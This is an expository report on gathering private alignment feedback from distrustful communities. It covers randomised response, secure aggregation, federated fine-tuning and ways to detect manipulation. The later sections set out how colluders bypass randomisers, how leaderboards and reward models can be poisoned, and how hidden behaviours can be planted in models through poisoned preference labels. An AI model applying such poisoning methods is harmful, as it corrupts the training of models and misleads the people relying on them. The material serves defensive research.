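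The other 32 studies had no true figures to check against, so they treated higher estimates of the sensitive behaviour as more accurate. On that assumption, randomised response had an average advantage of 0.28 on a statistical scale, which would raise an estimate of 15% to about 22%. The advantage grew with the sensitivity of the subject, from almost nothing to 0.40, so the method is more promising for questions about lost faith than for questions about a model's tone. But two thirds of the research used convenience samples such as psychology students, and only one study used Warner's original procedure, the one phones would apply to preference labels.

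Later studies had less encouraging results with the general public. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010), in *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique*, tried the method in a national telephone survey and eight internet surveys of American adults, and found respondents unable or unwilling to follow it. A newer variant, the crosswise model, asks people only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same. *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (2023) found that its results were more likely to differ from those of direct questions among highly educated groups, such as students. If a phone does the randomizing, its owner doesn't have to follow the instructions for it, but still has to trust that the phone protects them.

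Randomising can even make answers less honest. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) showed in nine experiments, reported in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, that people worry about an innocent answer looking like an admission. Randomised response often gave lower and less accurate estimates than direct questions. Some estimates were negative, which can happen because of the correction for noise. At ε = 1, flipping alone should produce 269 "first" messages from 1,000 people, even with no supporters. If people avoid sending that message and only 200 arrive, the correction gives an estimate of −149 supporters.

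A believer in the congregation who prefers the second answer has reason for the same worry. If his phone always sent his true choice, an observer would estimate about a 3% chance that he has lost his faith. With randomising, his phone has a 27% chance of sending "first", and if it does, the observer's estimate rises to 16%. The method protects doubters partly by bringing more suspicion on believers, who may object to this.

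In John and colleagues' experiments, the problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable or when the researchers presented it as desirable. A small change to the procedure, designed to make respondents less afraid of being misinterpreted, also helped. A developer could tell the whole congregation, including its leaders, that about half of all "first" messages come from people who chose the second answer.

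### Explaining the protection

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, asked American online workers to imagine using a health app. Participants saw 14 questions on subjects from exercise to substance use and chose which answers they would share with the app's server, without answering the questions. When the researchers explained the two forms of differential privacy by their definitions, participants shared slightly more under the central model (54%) than under the local one (50%). The company holds the true answers under the central model, so anyone who distrusts it would have reason to share more under the local one.

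The order reversed when the explanation stated whether the protection depends on trusting the company. People then shared 59% to 60% of the items under the local model and 53% under the central one. Plain language also improved understanding. When given a definition of the local model, 27% of people correctly answered a question about what the company's employees could learn, compared with 76% when given a description of who receives which data.

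In a follow-up, 142 people explained why they would withhold highly sensitive information even with differential privacy. About 37% said the information was too sensitive, 33% distrusted the technique, 30% feared a leak or hack, and 19% distrusted the app or technology companies (some gave several reasons). One respondent accepted that the technique might be good but added that "whether they will sell my private data to other parties is another thing".

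Some people dislike having noise added to their answers. Xiong and colleagues describe an experiment by Bullek and colleagues in which people could choose how often a virtual spinner would replace their answer. Three quarters chose the setting that replaced it most often, but a fifth chose the one that replaced it least, mainly because they wanted to answer truthfully. In a congregation that takes lying seriously, the imam as well as a statistician may need to approve a method that has members' phones send false answers on their behalf.

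Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, tested the explanations of differential privacy that people encounter. They condensed 76 descriptions from companies, the media and academic papers into six. They then asked 1,208 people whether they would share their salary or medical records, giving them either one of the six descriptions or no mention of privacy. None of the descriptions significantly changed people's willingness to share. Several made people more confident that hackers could not get their data, but none changed what people believed about the organisation collecting the data, and that organisation is the main worry of a community that distrusts a developer.

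A separate survey of 1,216 people showed that they do respond to clear statements about risk. Among those who worried about hackers, the odds of sharing were about three times as high when the researchers ruled out a hack as when they called it more likely than a break-in to the person's bank account. Tripling the odds would, for example, raise the proportion willing to share from 30% to 56%. Among people who worried about the police or other organisations getting their data, ruling out the risk roughly doubled the odds, but only lowering it had no significant effect. A developer that uses randomised response could therefore do better by saying truthfully that it never receives anyone's true answers than by quoting a value of ε.

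The two teams' results differ partly because Xiong and colleagues excluded from their main experiments anyone who twice failed to recognise the technique they had read about. Later work gives little support to the idea that a good enough explanation would persuade everyone else. In *Models Matter* (2024), Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues surveyed 698 people using labels that listed who could and could not see their data. Combining such a label with a short account of how the method works increased trust. The odds of people being willing to share were also 1.46 times as high under the local model, but no style of explanation changed their decisions. *Digital Contact Tracing* (2025), a small study of contact-tracing apps, also found no relationship between understanding the privacy protection and trusting the app.

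### The nearest tests with AI

None of these experiments asked people to judge a model's answers. No published trial appears to have tested how different protections for preference labels affect how many people in a distrustful community respond.

The closest study is a Swiss experiment, *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), in which 205 residents talked to a chatbot built on the language model Apertus. The researchers then asked whether they would donate their chatbot data for developing open-source AI. Some participants saw a label describing how the data would be used, some could set conditions on a consent dashboard, and others had both or neither. Almost everyone was willing to donate, so neither tool could raise willingness much. People with the dashboard felt more in control and used it to limit what their data could be used for, how it was stored and how long it was kept.

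The study attributes this generosity to a clear public benefit and low perceived risk, since many participants did not regard their anonymised questions as personal. It concludes that who asks, and why, may matter more than the consent screen. A commercial developer can't assume the same goodwill. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, and they rated it more sensitive than their religious or political views. They also refused to exchange personal data, such as emails and search histories, for premium or personalised features.

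### When more responses are worth the noise

Suppose a developer invites 1,000 people from a community and asks whether a model should advise someone who has lost their faith. Half of them trust the developer, and 70% of that half approve. The other half distrust it, and 30% approve, so the true approval rate for the community is 50%.

Without any protection, 60% of the trusting half respond, giving 300 answers, 210 of them approving. Only 10% of the distrustful half respond, giving 50 answers, 15 of them approving. Measured approval is therefore 225 out of 350, or 64%, when true approval is 50%. The usual standard error for 350 answers is 2.6 points, so the developer would be confident in a figure that is 14 points too high.

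To compare designs, we can combine the bias and the chance error into one typical total error:

√(bias² + standard error²)

Here it is √(14.3² + 2.6²), or about 14.5 points. Now suppose everyone's phone randomises the answer at ε = 1, and this protection persuades more of the distrustful half to respond without changing the trusting half's response rate.

| Protection | Response from the distrustful half | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical total error |
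|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 64.3% | 2.6 points | 14.5 points |
| ε = 1 | 10% | 64.3% | 5.7 points | 15.4 points |
| ε = 1 | 12% | 63.3% | 5.7 points | 14.5 points |
| ε = 1 | 20% | 60.0% | 5.4 points | 11.4 points |
| ε = 1 | 30% | 56.7% | 5.1 points | 8.4 points |

If the response from the distrustful half rises to 30%, the total error falls from 14.5 to 8.4 points, even though the noise doubles the standard error. The break-even rate is about 12%, so the protection has to attract only ten more people to offset the error from its noise. In Xiong and colleagues' most favourable experiment, stating the consequences made people share 6 to 8 percentage points more under the local model than under the central one. A similar increase in actual response would be enough here, but the choices in that experiment were hypothetical, and the participants had not refused to deal with the company.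 The break-even rate looks achievable, but this evidence gives no reason to expect the response to triple to 30%.

The size of the community also matters, because noise shrinks as more people answer, but bias does not. With 10,000 invitations, the break-even rate is only 10.2%. With 100 invitations, the total error is 16.4 points without protection and 17.4 points with randomised response, even if the distrustful half's response rate triples from 10% to 30%. In a small community, secure aggregation is a better choice if people will accept it, because it adds little noise to a total. With 1,000 invitations and the same rise in response rate, its total error would be 7.1 points.

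### Weighting without knowing who answered

Survey companies usually correct for low response by weighting. If a group makes up half the population but gives a seventh of the answers, each of its answers counts for more. In the unprotected survey, the developer could weight the 70% approval among trusting respondents and the 30% among distrustful ones equally and get 50%.

To do this, the developer has to know which respondents distrust it. Age and gender are poor substitutes, even if they are closely related to trust. Suppose half of the people invited are under 30, and 70% of the younger half distrust the developer, compared with 30% of the older half. Weighting the unprotected answers by age lowers the estimate only from 64.3% to 63.1%, because trusting people still answer more often within each age group.

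The developer therefore needs information about each person's trust, which people may be as reluctant to reveal as their answers. The developer can ask people to state openly whether they trust the company and randomise only the other answer. If 30% of the distrustful half respond, weighting then removes the bias and leaves a total error of 5.3 points. If phones have to protect both facts within the same ε of 1, they must choose from four possible messages, and the total error rises to more than 9 points, compared with 8.4 without weighting.

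An independent trustee can ease this conflict. When members join, the trustee asks whether they trust the developer, so it knows the proportions of trusting and distrusting members even among those who later don't respond. The employee who hands out single-use codes can draw them from two piles, one for each group, so the staff who store the answers see a member's group but not their name. The trustee then weights the answers and gives the developer only the final percentage.

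Secure aggregation can achieve something similar without a trustee who reads the answers. Each phone adds 1 to one of four encrypted totals, for example "distrustful and approves". The developer receives the four totals with a little noise and calculates the approval rate in each group. Changing one person's entry can alter two totals, so each total needs twice the usual noise, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 people. With 450 respondents, the weighted estimate has a total error of 2.4 percentage points. The developer still needs to know what share of the whole community distrusts it, perhaps from the trustee or an outside survey.

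Weighting also assumes that the people in a group who answer resemble those who don't. The 50 distrustful people who answered an unprotected survey may well be unusual, because they were willing to tell a company they distrust what they think about leaving a religion. If 45% of them approved instead of 30%, the weighted estimate would be 57.5%, and nothing in the data would show that it was wrong. Raising the response rate reduces this risk, because fewer people's views have to be inferred.

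### The cost to small groups

A survey can be accurate for a whole community but imprecise for the smaller groups within it. Suppose 200 women answer a question on which women are evenly divided. The standard error for this group is 3.5 points with true answers but 7.7 points with randomised response at ε = 1, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±15 points. If 60% of women actually approved instead, about one survey in ten would wrongly show a majority disapproving, compared with about one in 500 with true answers.

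The noise in secure aggregation has a similar bias against small groups. An error of 3 people in a total matters little among 1,000 respondents, but it is 1.5 percentage points in a group of 200 and 15 points in a group of 20. Minorities within a community, such as the congregation's doubters, therefore get the least reliable figures, though they often need protection most. Pooling doubters from many congregations gives better estimates but hides differences between the congregations.

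Repeating a survey makes the problem worse. In OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many of the ten funded teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day, which is a reason to survey people more than once. If a total ε of 1 has to cover two surveys of the same 200 women, the standard error of each rises to about 14 points. The developer could invite different women the second time, but a small community would soon have no one new to invite.

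### Whom each mechanism leaves out

Each mechanism loses different people, and a better privacy guarantee does not bring all of them back.

| Mechanism | People most likely to be missing | Ways to include some of them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising answers at the source | Those without a private phone, and those who regard flipped answers as lies or fear being misread | A die and a paper form |
| Secure aggregation | Those without a suitable phone, and those who don't trust a protocol they can't inspect | A shared device run by an organisation they trust |
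| Federated fine-tuning | Those with old phones, and those who never use a chatbot | A community server that accepts answers on paper |
| Independent data trust | Those outside the organisation that sets it up, including people who have left it | A trust that covers several organisations, or one for former members |
| Deliberative assembly | Those who refuse the invitation, lack the time or can't risk others seeing them there | Payment, childcare, or written discussions under pseudonyms |

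The first three normally rely on phones or the internet, which excludes some people and skews the mix of opinions in the sample. Some of OpenAI's teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism correlated with greater support for how AI models behave. Most teams struggled to recruit people with poor access to digital technology, partly because few recruitment platforms reached them. Anthropic's interviews with its own users have a similar weakness.

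Even when people can get online, the tools may not work for them. The Rappler team, based in the Philippines, held discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, and found transcription difficult with available speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper. If a developer analyses only the comments its software can transcribe, it leaves out people who took part. The Ubuntu-AI team tried to attract participants by building a platform that pays African artists for contributing to machine learning. Payment can help people who would otherwise lose wages, but a bank transfer creates a record of who took part, so a trustee might pay in cash.

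A trust can reach people without phones, but if it relies on an existing organisation, it depends on that organisation's membership list. A trust set up by a mosque's congregation would miss a man who left last year after losing his faith, though he may know better than any current member which advice would have helped. A union misses workers who never joined, and an association of trans people misses those who have told nobody. These people may distrust the organisation as much as the developer.

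Most people ignore an invitation to an assembly. Suppose a developer sent 15,000 letters, as the organisers in Snohomish County did, half to people who trust it and half to people who don't. If 6% of the first group and 1% of the second replied, it would have 450 volunteers who trust it and 75 who don't. A random draw for 40 seats would select about 34 from the first group and 6 from the second. Quotas for age and district would barely change this, for the same reason that weighting by age barely changed the survey.

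The organisers could instead ask about trust on the reply form and reserve 20 seats for people who distrust the developer. Seventy-five volunteers would be enough to fill those seats, but the volunteers would still be the one person in a hundred willing to spend 40 hours advising a company they distrust. Moats and Ganguly add that citizens' assemblies tend to favour people who attend them often and those with the loudest voices. Some members may therefore have little influence on the recommendations.

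Combining mechanisms can fill some of these gaps. The congregation's trustee could collect paper forms at the mosque, run a phone survey for members who would rather not be seen there, and ask an association of former Muslims to put the same question to its own members. If the results differ widely, the developer learns that its usual method misses people who think differently. But someone who belongs to two of these groups can answer twice, and an outsider can pretend to belong to any of them. Both are hard to detect when nobody is allowed to link answers to names.

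## Detecting manipulation when no one may read the answers

Keeping answers secret also hides false ones. One person may answer under twenty names, or a campaign group may pay people to give the answers it wants. Developers usually catch this by reading and comparing the answers, but the five mechanisms limit their ability to do so to different degrees. Randomised response also increases the effect of each false answer on the result.

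### What a developer can check with raw access

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, relies on such checks. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports simulated attacks on the site, using a record of 1.7 million votes. An attacker who could usually tell which model had written an answer needed 3,127 votes to lift the fifth-placed model to first, and 381 to lift the lowest model in the study by four places. The site's operators knew of no real attempt. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that rankings on similar sites, such as those for web design and search, are just as fragile.

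The site can require visitors to log in, limit how often they vote, and make them solve a puzzle for each vote. It can also test whether a visitor's votes look like everyone else's. But people may behave differently once they have to log in and are no longer anonymous, and an attacker can pass the voting test by following the published ranking whenever the target model isn't involved. The researchers concede that an attacker with enough money could escape detection by hiring many real people to vote as instructed.

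A developer that can read the raw alignment feedback can look for much the same signs: several answers from one device, comments with identical wording, a burst of answers within minutes, and raters who contradict themselves. Contradictions are weak evidence of bad faith, because the rater may simply have no firm opinion. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. On some trials, the page secretly replaced the answer they had chosen with the one they had rejected. They missed 91% of these swaps and often justified a choice they had not made. The result also suggests that people who distrust the developer's app might not notice if it recorded the wrong answer, even if it asked them to confirm it.

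Three of the mechanisms leave the developer with few of these checks:

| Sign of manipulation | Randomised answers | Secure aggregation | Federated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several answers from one device | Visible, unless a relay hides the senders | Visible, unless a relay hides the senders | Visible for phones, but not for the members behind a community server |
| Copied comments | There are no comments to compare | Hidden | Hidden |
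| Bursts of answers | Arrival times only | Arrival times only | Hidden, because labels stay on the device |
| Raters who contradict themselves | Lost in the noise | Hidden | Hidden |

If an honest member answers the same question twice at ε = 1 and the phone adds fresh noise each time, the two messages will disagree 39% of the time. If the phone resends its first message, as it should, the messages will always agree, so the developer learns nothing from comparing them.

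A trustee who holds the answers can still run all four checks. The organisers of a deliberative assembly can check members' identities when they arrive, and the other members can question anyone whose arguments sound rehearsed.

### Why noise magnifies false answers

A randomised message depends only slightly on the person's true answer, so a large change in opinion produces a small change in the messages. The developer has to scale up that change to recover the opinion. If colluders change the messages directly, the developer scales up their change too.

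Suppose 1,000 people take part, opinion is evenly divided, and 50 of them collude to make the first answer look more popular. They can do this in two ways.

**They lie but still randomise.** All 50 enter "first" and let their phones add noise as usual. Among the other 950 people, 475 prefer the first answer, so the developer's estimate averages 525 out of 1,000. The lies move the estimate by 2.5 percentage points, as they would in a survey without noise.

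**They bypass the randomiser.** The colluders alter the app so that it always sends "first". At ε = 1, the correction counts each "first" message as 1.58 people, to make up for supporters whose phones sent "second". The 50 colluders therefore count as 79 people, and the estimate moves by 5.4 points. At ε = 0.1, each "first" message counts as 10.5 people, so the 50 colluders count as 525 and an evenly divided community appears unanimous.

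Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that this weakness isn't peculiar to randomised response. For yes-or-no questions, with n participants of whom m collude, the error of any locally private method in which each person sends a single message can reach the order of

(1/ε) · (1/√n + m/n)

The first term comes from the noise and shrinks as more people take part. The second depends on the proportion who collude, so a larger survey doesn't reduce it if that proportion stays the same.

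Better statistics can't remove this error either. At ε = 1, a community in which 55.4% really prefer the first answer sends about 525 "first" messages per 1,000 people. An evenly divided community sends the same number if 50 of every 1,000 members collude to bypass the randomiser and send "first". Each message is a single bit, so the developer has nothing else to examine. Cheu and colleagues prove that no analysis of the messages can reliably tell two such cases apart.

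Questions with more options are more vulnerable to collusion, which is another reason to prefer two-option questions. With d options, colluders can distort the overall distribution by at least about √d/ε times their share of the participants. The obvious extension of randomised response, in which the phone sends one noisy bit for every option, lets them distort it by about d/ε times their share. A method in which each person sends only one bit in total comes close to the √d/ε minimum.

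Randomised response, the method that best protects people from the developer, is therefore also the most vulnerable to manipulation. Secure aggregation adds up answers that have not been randomised, so colluders who can send only 0 or 1 move the estimate by 2.5 points whatever the value of ε. Cheu and colleagues argue that their result supports using such cryptographic methods.

### Poisoned labels in a reward model

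False labels pass into the reward model, and from there into the main model's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues showed that it matters whether labels become false before or after phones randomise them. Let α be the fraction of false labels. If people lie and their phones then add noise, the error in the reward model's weights is at most proportional to

α + c/√n

If somebody changes the labels after randomisation, the bound becomes

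c · α + c/√n

The factor c, which is 2.16 at ε = 1 and 4.08 at ε = 0.5, now multiplies the effect of the false labels as well as the ordinary sampling error, as it does for a simple count. This result applies to a linear reward model whose labels cover all the relevant features of the text. Zhou and colleagues believe the extra c is unavoidable in this case but have not proved it.

They also used GPT2-large to compare the effects of making 10% of the labels false before randomising and after it. GPT-4o wrote 1,697 financial questions, each with a cautious and a risky answer, and the correct label always favoured the cautious one. They trained with direct preference optimisation, corrected for the noise, and another model compared the resulting answers with those of a model that had not had this training.

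| Privacy budget | Win rate, labels falsified before randomising | Win rate, labels falsified after randomising |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 69.6% ± 5.1 | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
| ε = 0.5 | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs, so the difference at ε = 1 could be chance, while the one at ε = 0.5 is more convincing. The difference arises because, at ε = 0.5, falsifying labels first leaves about 40% of the final labels wrong, while falsifying them afterwards leaves 44% wrong. The team picked the false labels at random, whereas a real attacker would choose the most damaging ones.

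*SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which poisoning 0.5% of the training examples planted hidden harmful behaviour in a model, and others in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate one. But *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can only add examples may need a large number of them. Colluders in a survey are closer to this weaker attacker, because they control only their own labels. If they can choose which questions to answer, however, they can concentrate on a few. Assigning questions at random makes this harder.

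A developer may not notice the damage from false labels. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels at random, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. It took 16% false labels to halve a small reward model's average margin between chosen and rejected answers, and 33% to halve a larger one's. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins almost destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the widest margins left most of it intact.

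Statistical tests detected even the 10% corruption, but they required several trained models or a reference known to be clean. A trustee could supply such a reference by collecting a few hundred labels in person from members it has met. If the reward model does much worse on those labels than on the rest, the rest may have been manipulated, though people may also answer differently in person.

### Proving that a hidden answer follows the rules

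A phone can attach a zero-knowledge proof to its message. This is a cryptographic proof that a hidden number meets some condition, and it reveals nothing else about the number. For a yes-or-no answer b, the condition can be

b · (1 − b) = 0

In secure aggregation, a range proof can show that each message contains either 0 or 1 without revealing which. This limits each message to one vote, so nobody can secretly add 500 to a total with a single message.

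A range proof doesn't help with randomised response, because a colluder who skips the randomising and sends "first" has still sent a valid message. The phone has to prove that it added the noise correctly. Even this proof doesn't stop a colluder who can see the random draw before he answers. If the phone is going to flip his answer, he can enter the opposite one, and the correctly applied flip produces the message he wanted.

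*Vεrity* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues) solves this by keeping the random draw encrypted. The phone computes the noisy answer without its owner seeing it, and the server checks the computation. Colluders can then only lie about their opinions, which brings the shift at ε = 1 back down from 5.4 points to 2.5. Each response takes about 24 minutes of computing for the participant and another 24 for the server, so a server running on a single machine would need about 17 days for 1,000 people.

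A much faster version takes the phone about 8 milliseconds, but someone who knows the true answer must sign it first, as a hospital could sign a test result. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* describes a method that takes the phone under two seconds and also assumes an authenticated answer. Nobody can certify which advice a man would really prefer to give a doubting Muslim, so these faster methods don't suit alignment feedback.

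Sun, Imola and He (2026), in *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*, offer a compromise that adds less than half a second per person. The phone first seals its answer and its own random numbers so that it can't change them later. The server then sends its own random numbers. The phone combines the two sets, calculates the noisy message and proves that it did so correctly. Its owner gets only one valid message but can look at it and refuse to send it.

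Suppose the 50 colluders all enter "first" and withhold every message that comes out as "second". If the developer counts only the messages that arrive, the estimate moves as follows:

| What the 50 colluders do | Shift at ε = 1 | Shift at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lie, and send whatever the phone produces | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Lie, and withhold unfavourable messages | 4.0 points | 27 points |
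| Bypass the randomiser | 5.4 points | 50 points |

For a yes-or-no question, the quick method therefore removes less than half of the shift. It is more useful when people choose from a long list, such as 100 possible principles for a model. If colluders can only send or withhold an honestly randomised message, their effect shrinks by a factor that grows with √k, where k is the number of options. Sun and colleagues prove this for three of the four encoding methods they studied.

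If the developer can't change the app, its server can still check for suspicious patterns, such as reports that resemble one another too closely. This limits the damage less than proofs do. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) also proposes detection methods. But a randomised preference label has only one part, and such patterns exist only in messages with many parts.

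### Limiting and comparing hidden contributions

In federated fine-tuning, clients send changes to a model, and one client's change can have far more effect than a single vote. The congregation's three branches had 600, 300 and 100 members, and their changes of +0.30, +0.20 and 0 averaged +0.24 when weighted by membership. If the smallest branch had sent −2.4 instead of 0, it would have cancelled out the other two.

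A limit on each contribution prevents this. In the first round, no honest change can be larger than 0.5 in either direction, because the share who prefer an answer lies between 0% and 100%. With that limit, the smallest branch can lower the average no further than +0.19. Clients can prove they kept to a limit without revealing their changes. *Armadillo* (2025) adds such proofs to secure aggregation. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) can also check that a hidden change points in roughly the same direction as a public reference.

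But the small branch could claim to have 1,000 members instead of 100. It would then get more than half the total weight, and a permitted change of −0.5 would turn the average negative, to about −0.14. So somebody has to check the number of members too. *PriRoAgg* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker can also keep every contribution below the limit and still teach the model a hidden behaviour.

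To catch such attacks, developers normally compare contributions. They might take the median instead of the mean, or discard the contributions furthest from the rest. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent this comparison by making each message look like random digits. Some systems therefore reveal the distance between each pair of contributions. In the congregation's one-number model, a developer that secretly ran one branch would know that branch's change and could use the distances to narrow every other branch's change to two possible values.

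The system that Hou and colleagues designed reveals less. Participants split their contributions into shares, distribute them among one another, prove that they did the calculations correctly, and jointly compute the comparison. The server learns only the result and some statistics summed over all participants. However, the privacy guarantee depends on the server following the protocol, and a community that distrusts the developer may not be willing to assume that it will.

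Such comparisons, encrypted or not, treat unusual contributions as suspect. Suppose five equally large branches send +0.30, +0.28, +0.26, +0.24 and −0.30. The mean is +0.16 and the median is +0.26. The last branch could be an attacker, or it could be an association of people who have left Islam, 80% of whom would help the man tell his family. In the second case, using the median removes almost all of their influence on the result.

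Comparing single preference labels doesn't expose colluders, because each label is either 0 or 1 and a colluder's vote looks the same as a sincere vote for the same option.

### Filters that run on unread text

Protected hardware could run most of the ordinary checks. People would send encrypted answers and comments, and a program inside the hardware would remove duplicates, compare the wording of comments, count the remaining answers and add noise to the total. Cheu and colleagues suggest a related remedy, using software attestation to show that a participant's device has randomised its answer. This would prevent colluders from using an altered app, but it would also exclude members who randomise their answers with a die and fill in a paper form.

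People can trust a filter that runs in protected hardware only if outsiders can inspect its code, but then an attacker can also read the code and write comments that pass. If the filter removes a genuine comment, no human can read the comment and correct the mistake.

Anthropic has seen how hard such mistakes are to find. In spring 2026, it let three outside groups study how people use Claude: a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, 2026). They analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May without reading any of them. A researcher wrote a question, such as what type of guidance the person was asking for, and Claude answered it for every conversation. The researchers saw only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

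The results depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions. A poorly worded question put conversations in the wrong categories, and this was hard to notice because nobody could check the original conversations. Anthropic's staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this, because every new dataset would have needed another privacy review.

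They instead tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the real data. A developer that tested a manipulation filter on public comments could make the same mistake. Members of a small religious community may share set phrases, which a filter tuned on the general public would flag as copied text.

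METR's study suggests a partial solution. The study relied on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI, so METR compared such estimates with known times from an earlier study and found a correlation. Similarly, a trustee could ask volunteers to write some genuine comments and some deliberate copies, mix them in with the real ones, and see which of the volunteers' comments the filter removes. This would reveal a badly designed filter, but not an attacker using methods the volunteers hadn't thought of.

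### One answer per person, without a name

Range proofs and limits do little to prevent manipulation if one person can take part a hundred times. An anonymous credential can enforce one answer per person to each question. The trustee checks that somebody belongs to the community and gives her phone a secret key that nobody can later link to her name. For each question, the phone combines this key with the question's number to produce a tag, and proves that the tag comes from a valid key. If she answers the same question twice, both answers carry the same tag and the server drops one. Her tags for different questions look unrelated, so the developer can't build a profile of her opinions.

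*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) recommends group signatures of this type to stop a client from submitting more than once. They improve on the trustee's single-use codes, which require members to trust an employee not to record who received which code. They also keep out fake participants created by the developer, as long as the developer doesn't issue the credentials.

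Credentials don't stop a member from selling her own, or a husband from answering on his wife's phone. A dishonest issuer can give credentials to invented members. Someone who belongs to both a mosque and an association of former Muslims can answer twice, once through each, unless the two organisations share an issuer, which would then learn that he belongs to both.

Even if all these repairs worked perfectly, fifty real members could each use a valid credential to send one valid answer that they don't believe. They might do it for money, out of loyalty to the imam, or to discredit the survey. No technical check can detect this, because their answers differ from sincere ones only in what the members privately believe. A developer can at most prevent noise from magnifying such answers and make them harder to organise.

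### When dissent looks like manipulation

Suppose an association of doubting Muslims asks its members to take the developer's survey. Within an hour, eighty of them choose the same options and paste the same sentence into the comment box. A filter would flag the burst of activity, the copied text and the uniform votes, but all eighty are real people giving their honest opinion. Organised answers are manipulation only if they are false, submitted more than once or designed to misrepresent what the community thinks.

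Computer scientists also study organised influence as something users may legitimately attempt. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of job applicants who all add the same formatting tag to their CVs, so that a company's software learns to associate the tag with a skill. The paper shows that private training weakens such campaigns because it limits how far any one example can change the model and then adds noise. A group therefore needs more members to have the same effect. This protection against attackers also makes it harder for a community to be heard. The job applicants' case is less clear-cut than the doubters', because the applicants supply misleading data, though for a purpose they consider fair.

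Tests of voting patterns are particularly dangerous for minorities. The test the researchers proposed for Chatbot Arena assumes that honest users have similar preferences, and flags anyone whose votes would be very unlikely for a typical user. Suppose the congregation's 1,000 members answer ten questions that each split them 26% to 74%, and that doubters choose the less popular answer 80% of the time and believers 20% of the time. At the researchers' threshold of 1%, the test flags everyone who chose the less popular answer at least seven times, which is about 0.1% of the believers and 88% of the doubters.

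If the developer removes everyone flagged, support for the less popular answer falls from 26% to about 20.5%, and the reward gap rises from 1.05 to 1.36, close to the 1.39 it was when the doubters stayed away. The filter would undo nearly all of what the privacy protection achieved by persuading the doubters to take part.

The choice of who runs the filter affects which genuine answers are at risk:

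| Who filters | What it can find out | Whose genuine answers it may remove |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the same devices or methods appear in several communities' surveys | Critics, and people unlike its usual users |
| Trustee | Whether each person is a member and, by asking them, what they meant | People missing from the membership list |
| Community | Who its members are, from personal acquaintance | Doubters, whom leaders may call infiltrators |

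A developer has the most experience with fraud, but it also has a reason to find fraud in feedback that would be expensive or embarrassing to follow. Anthropic's pilot shows one way to limit a developer's power to reject feedback. In its contracts with the three groups, Anthropic could object to their results only on grounds of user privacy, accuracy, its own confidential information, or information that would help people break its rules. It altered or removed some categories that described how users had evaded its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers which categories it had changed and why. A community could ask for a similar list of permitted grounds and the same explanation of any changes, though the developer would still decide whether those grounds applied.

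A trustee is usually the better choice, because it owes loyalty to both doubters and believers and can ask a member about a strange answer before rejecting it. The developer can still pass on warnings, for example that a group has targeted other surveys, and let the trustee decide. Community leaders can help confirm who belongs to the community, but they should not see the answers.

Whoever filters the answers should publish the rules before the survey opens and base them on how an answer arrived, not which option it favours. For example, a rule could exclude a second answer sent with the same credential. Such rules miss some colluders whom a test of voting patterns would catch. If the trustee runs such a test, it can give the developer the result with the flagged answers (26%) and without them (20.5%), and say how many people it flagged.

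## How the results are used, and how a community can check

Once a developer has an honest and accurate result, the community faces a different risk, which is what people do with it.

### Harm from an accurate total

In their 2014 textbook on differential privacy, Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth explain this limit with a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. An insurer reads the study and raises the premium of a man it knows smokes. The result has cost him money, but it doesn't violate differential privacy, because researchers would have reached it without him. Differential privacy limits what others learn from his record. It doesn't hide facts about smokers in general, which the study was meant to find.

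Now suppose the developer publishes a result for each branch of the congregation. The first answer, which helps the man tell his family, appeals to 20% of the largest branch, 30% of the middle one and 50% of the smallest. In the example, 80% of doubters and 20% of believers choose it. Anyone who knows these rates can estimate d, the share of doubters in a branch, from

0.8 · d + 0.2 · (1 − d) = share who prefer the first answer

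This gives 0% for the largest branch, 17% for the middle one and 50% for the smallest. Anyone who does this calculation would estimate a 50% chance that a man in the smallest branch has lost his faith, even if he never took part in the survey. Someone who had read his unrandomised answer without knowing the branch results would have estimated only 31%. Adding noise at ε = 1 would hardly help, because the branch's published count would usually still be between 47 and 53.

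People campaigning against the congregation would now know which branch to visit. If the developer also published members' reasons, the campaigners could learn which arguments persuade them. A developer can also do harm unintentionally, because a model trained on the overall result may respond to every user who mentions a mosque as if they agreed with the 74%, and refer someone with doubts to the imam.

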